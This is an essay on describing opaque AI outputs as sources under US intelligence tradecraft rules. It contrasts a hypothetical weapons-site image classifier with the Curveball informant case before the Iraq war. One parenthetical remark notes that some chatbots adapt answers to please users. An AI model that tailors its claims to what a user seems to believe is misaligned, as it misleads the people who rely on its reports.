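# Describing opaque AI outputs as sources in intelligence reports

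## What intelligence reports must say about their sources

Intelligence analysts write for readers who cannot check the facts themselves. A policymaker who reads that a foreign government is building a weapon has not seen the site, met the informant or read the intercepted message, and probably never will. In *ai and expertise*, a 2026 essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers hand their "senses and sense-making" to a service that can collect and interpret what they cannot. In return, under the rules of the US intelligence community (the agencies that the Director of National Intelligence oversees), analysts must state where a judgment comes from and what reasons there are to trust or doubt the source.

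The main rules date from 2015, and analysts have since begun to work with AI outputs. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* (2026), the military's Project Maven applies computer vision to operational imagery, and some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. The article also reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said analysts there are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. Much of this material is opaque output, meaning a model's classification, score, summary or answer whose basis the analyst cannot inspect. The analyst must still describe the source to the reader, but it is not obvious what an honest description would contain.

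### From the 2004 act to the first tradecraft standard

The duty to describe sources goes back to Section 1019 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. The section reaches analysts indirectly, by requiring the Director of National Intelligence to make a person or office responsible for the quality of finished intelligence, meaning reports that contain analysis and not just raw collection. That person or office must regularly review reports in detail and may not take part in producing any particular report. Each review should cover whether the reports "properly describe the quality and reliability of underlying sources", express uncertainty properly, and separate the underlying intelligence from the analysts' own assumptions. The Director briefs the congressional intelligence committees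 on the findings every year.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Director's office (ODNI), turned this reviewers' checklist into obligations for the people who write the reports. It is usually cited as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. The first of its nine tradecraft standards requires a report to properly describe the quality and credibility of its "underlying sources, data, and methodologies". Congress had mentioned only sources. Adding data and methodologies matters for AI because it is easy to think of a model as a method rather than a source. Analysts should identify both sources and methods, but the source descriptor, the instrument for describing quality, exists only for sources. An analyst who treats a classifier as a methodology still has to identify it, but has no set form for explaining its weaknesses.

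The third standard is also hard to apply to AI outputs. It requires reports to separate underlying information from judgments, which ODNI defines as conclusions that rest on information, analysis and assumptions. A satellite photograph is information, but when software labels it "suspected weapons site", the label has the form of a conclusion, although no analyst drew it.

### The four instruments of ICD 206

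ICD 203 refers analysts to ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) for the details of sourcing. The current version replaced one from October 2007 and is dated 22 January 2015 in the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. ODNI's own list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, is on an archived site with a notice that the community's policies are under review for compliance with executive direction, so ICD 206 may change.

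ICD 206 covers types of report that the agencies designate, chiefly assessments based on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. ODNI defines a source as "an originator or discrete parcel of data or information" whose material makes up, affects or helps to evaluate the basis of an analysis. Both an informant and a single report from that informant are therefore sources. ODNI's examples include persons, documents, quotations, data records, databases, tweets, emails and web pages. The list does not mention software, but it ends in "etc." and so is not exhaustive.

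Analysts must add a source reference citation, a numbered endnote, each time the text explicitly cites a source ("according to ...") and each time a specific part of the analysis, such as a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level, depends on a source. The note identifies the originator. For intelligence, this is the agency or unit that issued the report, or the country of the liaison service (a foreign intelligence service that shares information with one's own). The note then gives a unique identifier for finding the source, a title, a date and any page number. It also carries three security markings, one each for the note itself, the extracted information and the whole source document. The source descriptor comes last, unless it already appears in the main text. ODNI's *Source Citations*, the specification for encoding these notes, aims among other things to show collectors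 how often analysts use their material and to make judgments easier to trace to the collected information.

An appended reference citation is optional and covers material that complements the analysis without supporting any particular part of it, such as further reading, background or an insight from a conversation with an outside expert. Analysts list these citations separately, after the endnotes, each with a security marking, the means of finding the material if it is accessible, and a short explanation of why it is included. The explanation may record the use of an "analytic technique". ODNI limits appended citations to material that does not affect the outcome, so an analyst who regards a model as a technique still cannot mention it only here if a judgment depends on its output.

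The source descriptor is a short narrative of what affects the quality or credibility of one source. ODNI prefers to have it in the body of the report, next to the source if the text names one. If it is not there, it must be in the endnote. The factors it may cover are:

- accuracy and completeness;
- possible denial and deception, meaning an adversary's efforts to hide things from collectors or to plant false ones;
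- the age of the information and whether it still holds;
- technical elements of collection;
- the source's access, validation, motivation, possible bias and expertise.

Access refers to whether the source was in a position to know the information. For a human source, validation means asset validation, the collecting agency's checks that the person has the access claimed, is reliable and is not under hostile control. Analysts are to describe the factors on the list that bear on the judgment at hand, but they need not cover every factor. They are also to note when the information is much older than the document that contains it.

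Finally, the source summary statement assesses all of a report's sources together. It should describe their overall strengths and weaknesses, identify the sources most important to the key judgments, and note where sources meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another. ODNI "strongly" encourages the statement but does not require it, and considers it more important when the report or its sources are more complex, or when there are more sources.

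In a crisis, the rules let an agency send out a report with incomplete sourcing and reissue it in full within 30 days. An agency may also ask for an exemption for a type of report if mission-critical circumstances consistently prevent compliance. Anything meant for public release omits the sourcing, so outsiders seldom see how analysts apply these rules.

### Original sources, borrowed descriptors, records and new kinds of source

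Four provisions of ICD 206 get little attention in ordinary use, and a good deal turns on them once a model is involved.

Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information "in a form appropriate for use in analysis". If a summary repeats an embassy cable, the analyst should cite the cable. The rule mentions form because readers sometimes can't use raw material, such as an untranslated recording. Originality and usable form can conflict when the source is a classifier's score for a photograph. The photograph is more original than the score, but the analyst may see nothing in it that suggests a weapon.

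Descriptors for intelligence and diplomatic sources must come from the source documents. An analyst who substantially changes a descriptor must indicate the change and explain why. Analysts may write their own descriptors only for publicly available information that did not come through an intelligence community open-source report. This makes sense for informants, since the collecting agency knows the person and the analyst usually does not. The rule also means that a descriptor can be no better than what the originator supplied. If a model's output arrives with a number but no description of the model, the analyst has nothing to derive a descriptor from.

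The agency that produces a report must keep, for at least a year, a record of any source that may change or vanish. ODNI's examples are internet postings, an analyst's phone conversation, and chat transcripts or briefings that no agency stores systematically. For reports with a stated time horizon, such as National Intelligence Estimates, the agency must keep the information for that horizon or for five years, whichever is shorter. A chatbot's answer fits this rule well, because the same question may get a different answer the next day. A model's score also fits if the developer later replaces the model. However, a record of the score doesn't explain how the model produced it.

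If a new type of source does not fit the elements of the endnote, agencies must refer it to the ODNI authority that implements the directive. That authority then considers issuing guidance, which takes the form of an Intelligence Community Standard. ODNI issued one in December 2024 for public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it covers services that run on AI.

### The letter-and-number grade

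Besides the source descriptor, which is prose, intelligence officers use a much more compact notation, the NATO or Admiralty scale, which goes back to the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division around the time of the Second World War. ICD 206 does not call for it, but Americans who handle human sources are familiar with it. The U.S. Army field manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* has an appendix with a source and information reliability matrix. The definitions below condense a NATO standard of January 2003, whose wording Valentina Dragos posted in a working group's online forum.

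| Grade | Reliability of the source | Grade | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed: certainly comes from a different source than the information already held |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, with some doubt in the particular case | 2 | Probably true: independence uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
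| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, but consistent with the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: has proved to deserve no confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
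| F | Cannot judge: no previous use | 6 | Cannot judge: nothing to compare it with |

The letter depends on the source's record, and the number depends on how the new item compares with other information. Raters must consider the two independently. In the standard's example, a report from a usually reliable source is rated B2 if it is probably true and B6 if there is no other information to compare it with.

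The reason for the separation is that the two really do come apart. An honest informant can pass on a false rumour in good faith, and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. If a rater raised the number because the letter was good, the reader would count the source's reputation twice. The reader would also lose the warning in a grade such as B5, where a source with a good record contradicts most of what is known. (Whether raters manage to keep the axes apart is another matter, and experiments give reason for doubt.)

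F and 6 come last in their columns, but they mean that the grader does not know, so a source graded F may turn out to be excellent. A new model would start at F, as a new informant does, because its reliability is not yet known. The numbers measure agreement with what analysts already believe. This is usually a sensible guide, but it is less so for a secret weapons programme, because a true report of one may well break with the established pattern and be graded 4.

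### Secrecy, complexity and missing inputs

An analyst needs facts about a model to describe it, but may be unable to get them for any of three distinct reasons.

The first cause of opacity is secrecy. The maker knows what data the model was trained on and how it performed in tests, but keeps this private. A company may want to protect its product, or another agency may be protecting a classified programme. A contract, a clearance or an order can release this information. Two measures in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, would help. The intelligence community's chief data officer is to set minimum standards for documenting training data, and each agency must enter its models in a central registry once the community's chief AI officer has designated one. However, the directive guarantees documentation standards only for imputed, augmented or synthetic data, and it leaves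 the content of registry entries to be decided later. Only its risk-management framework applies to free public tools that an agency uses lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

Complexity is a different obstacle because it remains even after full disclosure. An analyst could have every parameter of an image classifier and still be unable to explain a score. The model combines pixel values through a very large number of learned weights, and no particular weight stands for a fence or a ventilation stack. People can test the model on cases where they know the answer and count its errors, and ODNI requires agencies to test their AI for unexpected shifts in performance and to audit it periodically. This can establish how often the model is right, but not why it gave a particular answer about a particular building.

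Inputs are missing when an agency has kept an AI output but not the material that went into it, such as a summary without the documents or a score without the images. Even a simple, fully published model is then opaque, because nobody can rerun it on the same material. ODNI wants agencies to keep data traceable between inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". They have to do this in advance, because neither a contract nor a test can recover a deleted file. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft*, a 2026 trade-press article, describes how a generated summary can have the structure and confidence language of finished intelligence with no recoverable sourcing behind it. A reviewer also can't ask the analyst which source supported a sentence, as was once possible, because no analyst wrote it.

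ICD 505 provides that agencies should, "when relevant", design and deploy AI so that their staff can meet the standards of ICD 203 and ICD 206. Staff also remain responsible for the analysis and decisions they derive from AI.

### A classifier flags a building

In a hypothetical case, a US agency licenses an image classifier from a company. The classifier uses satellite images to score how closely a building resembles known biological weapons sites, from 0 to 1. It flags any building that scores above 0.8 as a "suspected biological weapons site". An analyst who follows one country's weapons programmes receives a flag for a two-storey building on the edge of an industrial estate, with a score of 0.91. The flag includes the building's coordinates, the model's version number, the date of the run and the most recent image.

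The image shows a flat roof, ventilation equipment, a wall and a loading bay. The building could be a biological weapons plant, a vaccine maker or a food laboratory, and the outside usually reveals little about which. The system scored a composite of images from six weeks, rather than this single image. It then deleted the composite and kept no list of the images used. The company treats its training data as a trade secret. Its brochure gives an accuracy of 95 per cent but does not describe the test.

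The analyst now works through the factors in ICD 206.

| Descriptor factor | What the analyst can write | What the analyst cannot fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and completeness | The company's figure of 95 per cent, marked as unverified | How often flags are wrong for buildings like this one |
| Denial and deception | Whether the country is known to hide or disguise sites | Whether a decoy or a false roof would change the score |
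| Age and currency | The date of the run and of the latest image | The dates of the other images, and the age of the training data |
| Technical elements of collection | The satellite and resolution behind the latest image | The same for the rest of the composite |
| Access | The model had the outside of the building only | Which visible features produced the score |
| Validation | Whether the agency approved the tool for this use | Whether anyone tested it on confirmed sites outside its training data |
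| Motivation | The company's commercial interest in a model that finds things | Whether the developers preferred false alarms to missed sites |
| Possible bias | Nothing specific | Which countries and building types dominate the training data |
| Expertise | The task for which the company sells the model | Whether the model learned signs of weapons work or signs of something else |

Some factors used to describe human sources apply to software better than one might expect. Pangea Research's explainer on the 2024 standard compares a model's training data to a human source's access, its accuracy rate to reliability, and its known failure modes to limitations. The comparison is useful but imprecise about access, which for an informant means what the person could see of this building. Training data concern other buildings, so they are closer to what the directive calls expertise. Motivation applies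 least well. An analyst could truthfully write that a classifier has no motive to lie, but that might wrongly reassure a reader. The people who trained the model made the choices that could bias the score, and the analyst has no information about those choices.

The gaps also have different causes. The facts about training and tests are missing because they are secret, and a firmer contract might have secured them. The features behind the score are unknown because the system is complex, and the company itself may be unable to name them. The dates of the deleted images are missing inputs, and they are lost unless somebody can reconstruct the list from another archive.

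The analyst could honestly say in the endnote that a commercial image classifier gave the building a score of 0.91, using exterior satellite images from a six-week period, and that the developer claims 95 per cent accuracy, which the agency has not verified. The endnote could add that the agency did not retain the composite and that the features behind the score are unknown. All of this is accurate, and it at least mentions most of the listed factors. A reader would learn that the flag deserves caution, but could not tell whether nine in ten such flags are right or one in a hundred.

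If an informant had reported the same building, the source descriptor might have had just as many gaps on the first day. But the analyst could then have asked the collecting agency where the informant worked, who else was in the room and who was paying him, and someone would have been in a position to find out.

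## Curveball: a source that US analysts could not question

Human sources are easier to check than models only if someone can and will check them. Nobody properly checked an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. In October 2002 the US intelligence community relied on him in a National Intelligence Estimate, its most authoritative form of assessment, which judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led team that searched the country, found no stockpiles and no evidence of mobile weapons plants.

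In *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, is the main public account of the Curveball affair. Much like the user of an opaque AI output, the analysts in that account had plenty of material from the source but little means of finding out what it was based on. The likeness is limited, though, and some of the differences favour the model.

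### What reached Washington

Curveball flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, an investigation that drew on about 30 current and former intelligence officials, he first told immigration officers that he had embezzled government money. After they sent him to a refugee centre, he said instead that he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew germs. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001.

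As a liaison service, the BND shared the results but refused to let US officers interview him, saying he would not speak to Americans. US analysts therefore worked from translated summaries. The Los Angeles Times reported that BND officers usually interviewed him in Arabic through a translator, although he sometimes spoke English and was starting to learn German. The officers wrote summaries in German, which a team from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) translated into English and summarised again. CIA artists made detailed drawings from his rough sketches, which analysts then studied.

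The Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA's branch for human intelligence, was the last link before the analysts. It sent out almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. The Commission found that the service did not even try to establish whether he was truthful. A service official told the Commission's staff that the service saw itself as just a "conduit". In its view, validating a source was solely the analysts' job, and a source was validated if they found the information credible.

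The Commission rejected this and set out who should check what. Analysts can check whether a source's statements are consistent with one another, whether they are technically plausible, and whether someone with the access he claims could know such things. The rest of asset validation, including any test of his motives, falls to the collecting agency. Validation is harder when a liaison service denies others access to the source, but the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs spies, routinely tries to do it even then.

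One American saw Curveball before the war, once, in May 2000. He was a Defense Department employee on loan to the Directorate of Operations, and a Los Angeles Times investigation describes him as a doctor. Curveball had reported an accident that killed 12 workers at a weapons site, and the doctor drew his blood to look for signs of exposure to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive. In a common version of the story, no American met Curveball before the war. For example, the newspaper's earlier article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* states that the CIA never had access to him, although it also describes a meeting.

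The BND introduced the visitor as a German, and he kept quiet because he was not fluent in German. He noticed that Curveball seemed to have a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, though the BND had said he spoke none. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of declassified documents, reports that the visitor was not even sure Curveball was who he said he was. The visitor told CIA officials about his concerns informally, and the analysts on the case knew he was worried about Curveball's drinking. An email with his doubts reached supervisors on 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council.

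Five senior officials at Germany's BND told the Los Angeles Times that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. They described his information as vague, mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm. They said he had visited only one of the six sites he named and had only heard rumours of the accident. The Commission, however, reported that he claimed to have been there when it happened. The translations and summaries may have turned a rumour into an eyewitness report, but the public record does not show whether they did.

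These officials spoke anonymously, after the failure, and had an obvious interest in shifting the blame. The BND had also continued to back Curveball officially, and in December 2002 it agreed to let the US use his information publicly if the US protected him. But a document from the time supports part of the officials' account. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany told headquarters that the BND had been unable to verify his reporting, and urged "the most serious consideration" before anyone used it on such an important subject. The BND seems to have stood by its source in formal exchanges while expressing doubts in private.

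### How "suggests" became "has"

US assessments of Iraq's biological warfare (BW) programme became steadily firmer after Curveball began talking. The quotations below come from *Case Study*. The analysts most committed to Curveball worked at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence.

| Date | Document or speaker | What readers or listeners learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | National Intelligence Estimate on BW worldwide | Iraq was "probably continuing work to develop and produce BW agents" |
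| 2000 | Update to that estimate | New information "suggests that Baghdad has expanded its offensive BW program" |
| December 2000 | Special Intelligence Report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | WINPAC report | Iraq "continues to produce at least…three BW agents" |
| Late September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to Senate committees | "we know Iraq has developed a redundant capability" to produce agents in mobile units |
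| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons |

The December 2000 report described its sourcing fairly well. Readers could tell that there was one source, that his reporting only suggested the conclusion, and that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2002 all three warnings had gone, although the BND had finished interviewing Curveball a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times reported that the CIA had received no new intelligence on Iraq's germ weapons in the meantime. Analysts had instead calculated the maximum output of seven mobile laboratories running nonstop for six months, although Curveball claimed to have seen only one.

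The analysts had some other reasons for concern, including Iraq's failure to account for its old stockpiles and its possession of equipment with both civilian and military uses. But the Commission found that the trucks were instrumental in the change, and that the estimate relied mainly on Curveball for its information about them. Readers could not have known this, because the estimate credited the information to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on mobile facilities, while the other sources had supplied one each.

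The estimate also described Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence community deemed "credible". According to the Commission, the drafters apparently meant only that his reporting was technically plausible. An ordinary reader would take the word to mean that he could be trusted. Analysts can judge for themselves whether reporting is plausible, but they rely on the collector to check whether the source can be trusted, and the word "credible" concealed that the collector had not done this.

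Curveball's reports also influenced assessments of subjects he had not reported on. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had gradually been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country producing and hiding biological weapons was probably doing the same with chemical ones. The Commission calls this "layering", which means building one assessment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first.

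### Why the analysts believed him

Curveball's story fitted what analysts already knew. Iraq had hidden a large biological programme before 1991 and admitted it only in 1995, and UN inspectors had long speculated that Iraq used vehicles to avoid detection. In 1994 they stopped trucks marked as ice cream vans in Baghdad, but the trucks contained only ice cream. The analysts had underestimated Iraq before the Gulf War and did not want to do so again.

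He also gave them a great deal of engineering detail. In December 2002, a CIA official listed these reasons to believe him in a memorandum. His reporting was detailed and technical, and technical intelligence had confirmed the layout of facilities he described. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation. US contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked. A second émigré had reported that Iraqis filled munitions with agent from a mobile facility.

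Most of this was true, but it was weaker evidence than it looked. A working design shows that somebody could build such a plant, not that Iraq had built one. A regional group chief in the Directorate of Operations argued at the time that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a location, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She also suspected that he had taken some of his details from published material. According to the Los Angeles Times, when the chief analyst on the case said at a meeting that she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, the group chief replied that he had got them there too.

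Detail is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a liar would find it hard to supply. Curveball had trained as a chemical engineer, so he could describe tanks and pumps whether or not they had ever been mounted on a truck. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a truthful engineer would give this much detail 90% of the time and a lying engineer 60% of the time. The detail would then multiply the odds that the source is truthful by only 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6).

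The analysts also had evidence against Curveball's account. He had described how trucks drove in and out of a warehouse at Djerf al-Naddaf, southeast of Baghdad. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route. Analysts "set that information aside", according to the Commission, because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his story. They also suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive US intelligence.

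This was possible, since Iraq did try to deceive satellites. But analysts gave the same explanation for almost all the evidence that did not fit. When imagery did not show mobile equipment at a site that another source had named, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it. When UN inspectors searched for years without success, a CIA memorandum treated this as a sign that the trucks were "well hidden". Analysts can't learn anything from a failed search if they expect it to fail whether or not the weapons exist. A UN team visited the warehouse on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech. It found a solid six-foot wall around most of the building and no garage doors, and its samples tested negative for biological agents.

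Warnings about the man himself also had little effect. In early 2001 the BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that much of his reporting was probably true, but that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators. That autumn Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, had lunch with a BND representative. By Drumheller's account, the representative told him that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and was probably a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this if pressed.

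Others dispute parts of this story. According to Prados, Tenet wrote in his memoir that the BND man later denied using the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Readers of the October estimate did not receive even this milder warning. Drumheller told the Commission that at the time he had thought the matter "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other reporting to support their case.

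The Germans seem to have made a similar assumption. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that their American colleagues repeatedly assured them that three or four other sources had corroborated the story. Americans, in turn, cited the BND's official support as one reason for believing it.

### Reports that nobody withdrew

The other sources turned out to be little help. One, an asylum seeker whom the Commission calls "the second source", gave a single report of transportable facilities in June 2001, then contradicted it in October 2003. The Defense HUMINT Service reported the recantation but had not recalled or corrected the original report when the Commission wrote in 2005. Another source supplied one report through a foreign service that would not identify him to the Americans.

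The worst lapse concerned a man whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had brought to the DIA. He reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and in May 2002 the Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice to that effect. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from him, which was not always obvious from the text.

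By July 2002 analysts were using his report again. It went into the October estimate and then, almost nine months after the notice, into Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew of the notice attended the meetings where Powell's staff and the CIA checked the speech. He later said he had not realised that the passage under discussion came from this source.

Curveball's own reports remained in use even longer. In spring 2003, US troops found two trailers carrying equipment, and Curveball picked out parts in photographs that were like those he had described. An unvalidated source thus helped identify the evidence that was supposed to confirm his reports. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers to make hydrogen.

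CIA analysts went to Baghdad and interviewed Curveball's former supervisors, friends and family. They learned that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records later showed that he was abroad at the time of the accident in 1998. In October 2003, the analysts told the head of the Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false", but managers at headquarters hesitated. The Los Angeles Times reported that one analyst who pressed the point was accused of "making waves" and had to leave his office.

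In March 2004 the BND finally let a CIA officer question Curveball, and Curveball could not explain the wall. The CIA and the Defense HUMINT Service formally recalled all his reporting in May 2004, 14 months after the invasion. Tracing the reports alone took more than a month. The agencies also had no electronic way to track which finished assessments had relied on which sources, so correcting the conclusions was harder than withdrawing the reports.

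### What an opaque model has in common with Curveball

The first similarity is that the analyst with the flagged building knows the classifier only through what the company supplies, just as WINPAC knew Curveball only through summaries of summaries. In both cases, intermediaries may also change the material. Turning a score of 0.91 into the words "suspected biological weapons site", as the company's software does, involves an interpretive choice like those the translators and artists made in 2000.

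The comparison is closest where secrecy is the obstacle. Once the BND relented, one skilled interviewer needed only about a week to conclude that Curveball was lying. A company that opened its files might settle some questions about a classifier just as quickly, such as whether it had ever tested the model on a real weapons site. But full disclosure would not explain the score of a complex model, and there is no equivalent of confronting it with the photograph of the wall and asking for an explanation. (One can put the question to a chatbot, but its answer is another output that needs checking.)

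Similarly, no one may take responsibility for validating an AI tool. The company that sells it may leave the customer to decide whether it suits a particular use. The office that bought it may think its job was to deliver the scores, and the analyst may assume someone tested the tool before it appeared on the agency's system. ODNI now requires agencies to test their AI, which assigns the duty on paper. But the CIA also had an established system for validating human sources in 2000, and it did not help with Curveball, whose reports came through a different agency that said validating him was not its job.

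Analysts can do little by themselves to check a flag like the one on this building. They can ask whether it is consistent with other information, whether a weapons plant could fit into such a building, and whether the relevant features would be visible from above. Both a secret weapons plant and a vaccine maker might pass all three checks. An analyst who has only a score and a brochure can't do the remaining checks, which are to confirm what the developers trained the model on, measure its errors on known sites, and make sure that no adversary tampered with the data.

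Detail misleads in both cases, and more easily with a model. A score to two decimal places, with exact coordinates and a version number, looks like the product of careful measurement. The coordinates may be accurate while the label is wrong, just as Curveball described a real warehouse. The problem is greater with a language model, which can write fluent technical prose about fermenters on request. The detail is about as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, so the ratio in the earlier calculation is close to one. An analyst who confirms the details online may be repeating the chief analyst's mistake in 2002, because the model may have learned them from the same pages.

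Recall would be difficult for the same reason as with the fabricator from the exile group. Suppose the company discovers that its classifier mistakes a common type of cold store for a weapons plant. Besides notifying customers, somebody would have to find every flag from the affected version and every assessment that used one, then warn the readers of those assessments. If analysts had written only "according to imagery analysis", nobody could identify the assessments. The endnotes that ICD 206 requires would help a good deal, provided they give the version and the date of the run.

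### Where the parallel breaks down

Before the war, the Americans had one silent meeting with Curveball, and late in 2002 the BND let them submit written questions. Even with better access, they could not have learned how often he was right, because nearly all his reports concerned one secret programme about which the truth was unknown. The Los Angeles Times reported that under questioning he grew moody, confused places and dates, and largely stopped cooperating after he received asylum.

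An agency can run a classifier on thousands of buildings whose purpose it already knows and count the errors. It can also paint out a wall or a loading bay in an image and see whether the score changes. Nothing like this is possible with an informant, which is the strongest reason to resist the comparison with Curveball. But counting errors requires ground truth (independently established facts), and confirmed biological weapons sites are rare. Both tests also require access to the model. An analyst who has only a stored score from a version the company has since withdrawn is not much better placed to question it than WINPAC was to question Curveball.

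Motive is another real difference. The CIA concluded that Curveball probably lied because he wanted permanent asylum, and an image classifier wants nothing of the kind. Its errors come from its data, its design and the choices of its makers, and they are likely to recur in similar cases, so testers have a chance of finding the pattern. A liar may adapt his story to whatever the last interviewer seemed to believe. (Some chatbots do this too, in so far as their makers have trained them to please.)

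But the lack of a motive also removes some useful clues. The group chief who distrusted Curveball had noticed that his reporting improved while he needed help with resettlement and declined once he had his papers. Others were uneasy about his drinking, his disappearances and the English he was not supposed to speak. None of this proved he was lying, and the Commission remarks that the early signs pointed more to instability than to a lack of credibility. But the signs did prompt experienced officers to ask questions, whereas a classifier returns its score in the same format whether it is right or wrong about a building.

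The third difference is that software can be copied. Curveball was one man describing one programme in one country, yet his claims affected assessments of chemical weapons, a presidential address and the views of allied services. Several agencies and their foreign partners could use the same classifier on every country they watch. A single fault would then appear in many reports at once, and readers might mistake the agreement between them for corroboration. The Commission found that something similar happened in 2002, when Western services shared intelligence without sharing its sources and so confirmed one another. On the other hand, agencies that keep proper records can search for every use of a faulty version, which they could never do with a rumour.

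### Whether a better descriptor would have prevented the error

Readers of the October 2002 estimate should have had a source descriptor with the following facts. The source was an Iraqi émigré handled by a liaison service that refused US access to him, and no US agency had validated him. The one American who had met him came away with doubts, another service had noted behaviour typical of fabricators, and imagery contradicted part of his account. Nearly all the reporting on mobile facilities came from him. CIA analysts working on Iraq's biological weapons had access to all of this information before the estimate went to press.

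Some evidence suggests that such a text would have made a difference. Powell spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. CIA officials told him of doubts about a separate report, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, and according to a note in *Case Study* he left it out for that reason. Drumheller was surprised to learn how much depended on Curveball, and the head of the Directorate of Operations told the Commission that he did not recall knowing this in December 2002. A plain statement that so much depended on one man would have informed both officials as well as the policymakers. ICD 206 now encourages such a statement in the source summary but does not require it.

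The analysts who drafted the judgment, by contrast, knew about the hangover, the wall and the unstable behaviour, and still believed Curveball. At a meeting on 19 December 2002 the group chief set out her objections in detail, but the WINPAC analyst prevailed. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and played down the doubts in his written summary. The Commission attributes the error mainly to strong assumptions about Iraq, which led analysts to accept one unvetted source as sufficient evidence. A descriptor could not have corrected those assumptions, and the analysts who held them would have written the descriptor.

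It is also unclear how much the estimate mattered to the decision to go to war. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that Congress had requested the estimate and that, before it was complete, Vice President Dick Cheney had stated that Iraq possessed biological weapons. When the doctor who had met Curveball sent his email on the eve of Powell's speech, his supervisor replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said. The supervisor later told Senate investigators that this was only his opinion.

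A better descriptor would probably have made the estimate more cautious and changed a passage in Powell's speech, while leaving the analysts' beliefs and perhaps the war itself unchanged. Even then, the facts would have had to reach whoever wrote the descriptor, and the CIA did not share its operational messages about Curveball with analysts at other agencies. Under today's rules, those analysts would have had to take their descriptor from the reports of the Defense HUMINT Service, which had checked nothing. The analyst with the flagged building depends on the company in the same way, but the agency could test the classifier without the company's cooperation if it had a copy and enough known sites, and if some office accepted the job.

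## Citing the model as a source

In December 2024, ODNI issued Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which explains how to apply ICD 206 to material from outside the agencies' own classified collection. It replaced a 2017 standard that was not public, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research reports that the 2017 text did not mention AI, while the new one has citation requirements for machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. In effect, ODNI treats an AI output that supports a judgment like any other source, so analysts have to cite and describe it.

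The details given here about those requirements come from secondary accounts, not from ODNI's own text. The main ones are Pangea Research's explainer, the blogger Ervin Zubic's checklist *ICS 206–01*, and *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a post by Babel Street, which sells tools for open-source intelligence (OSINT).

### Which outputs the standard covers

The standard covers three categories of material. Publicly available information is anything that members of the public could see, request, subscribe to or buy. Commercially available information is data that companies customarily sell, lease or license to non-governmental customers, as well as data that a company knowingly supplies to the government alone. Open-source intelligence is what analysts produce from only these two kinds of material to answer an intelligence question. Pangea Research's examples of the three are, in order, a news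 article, a commercial satellite image, and an assessment of troop movements that combines the two.

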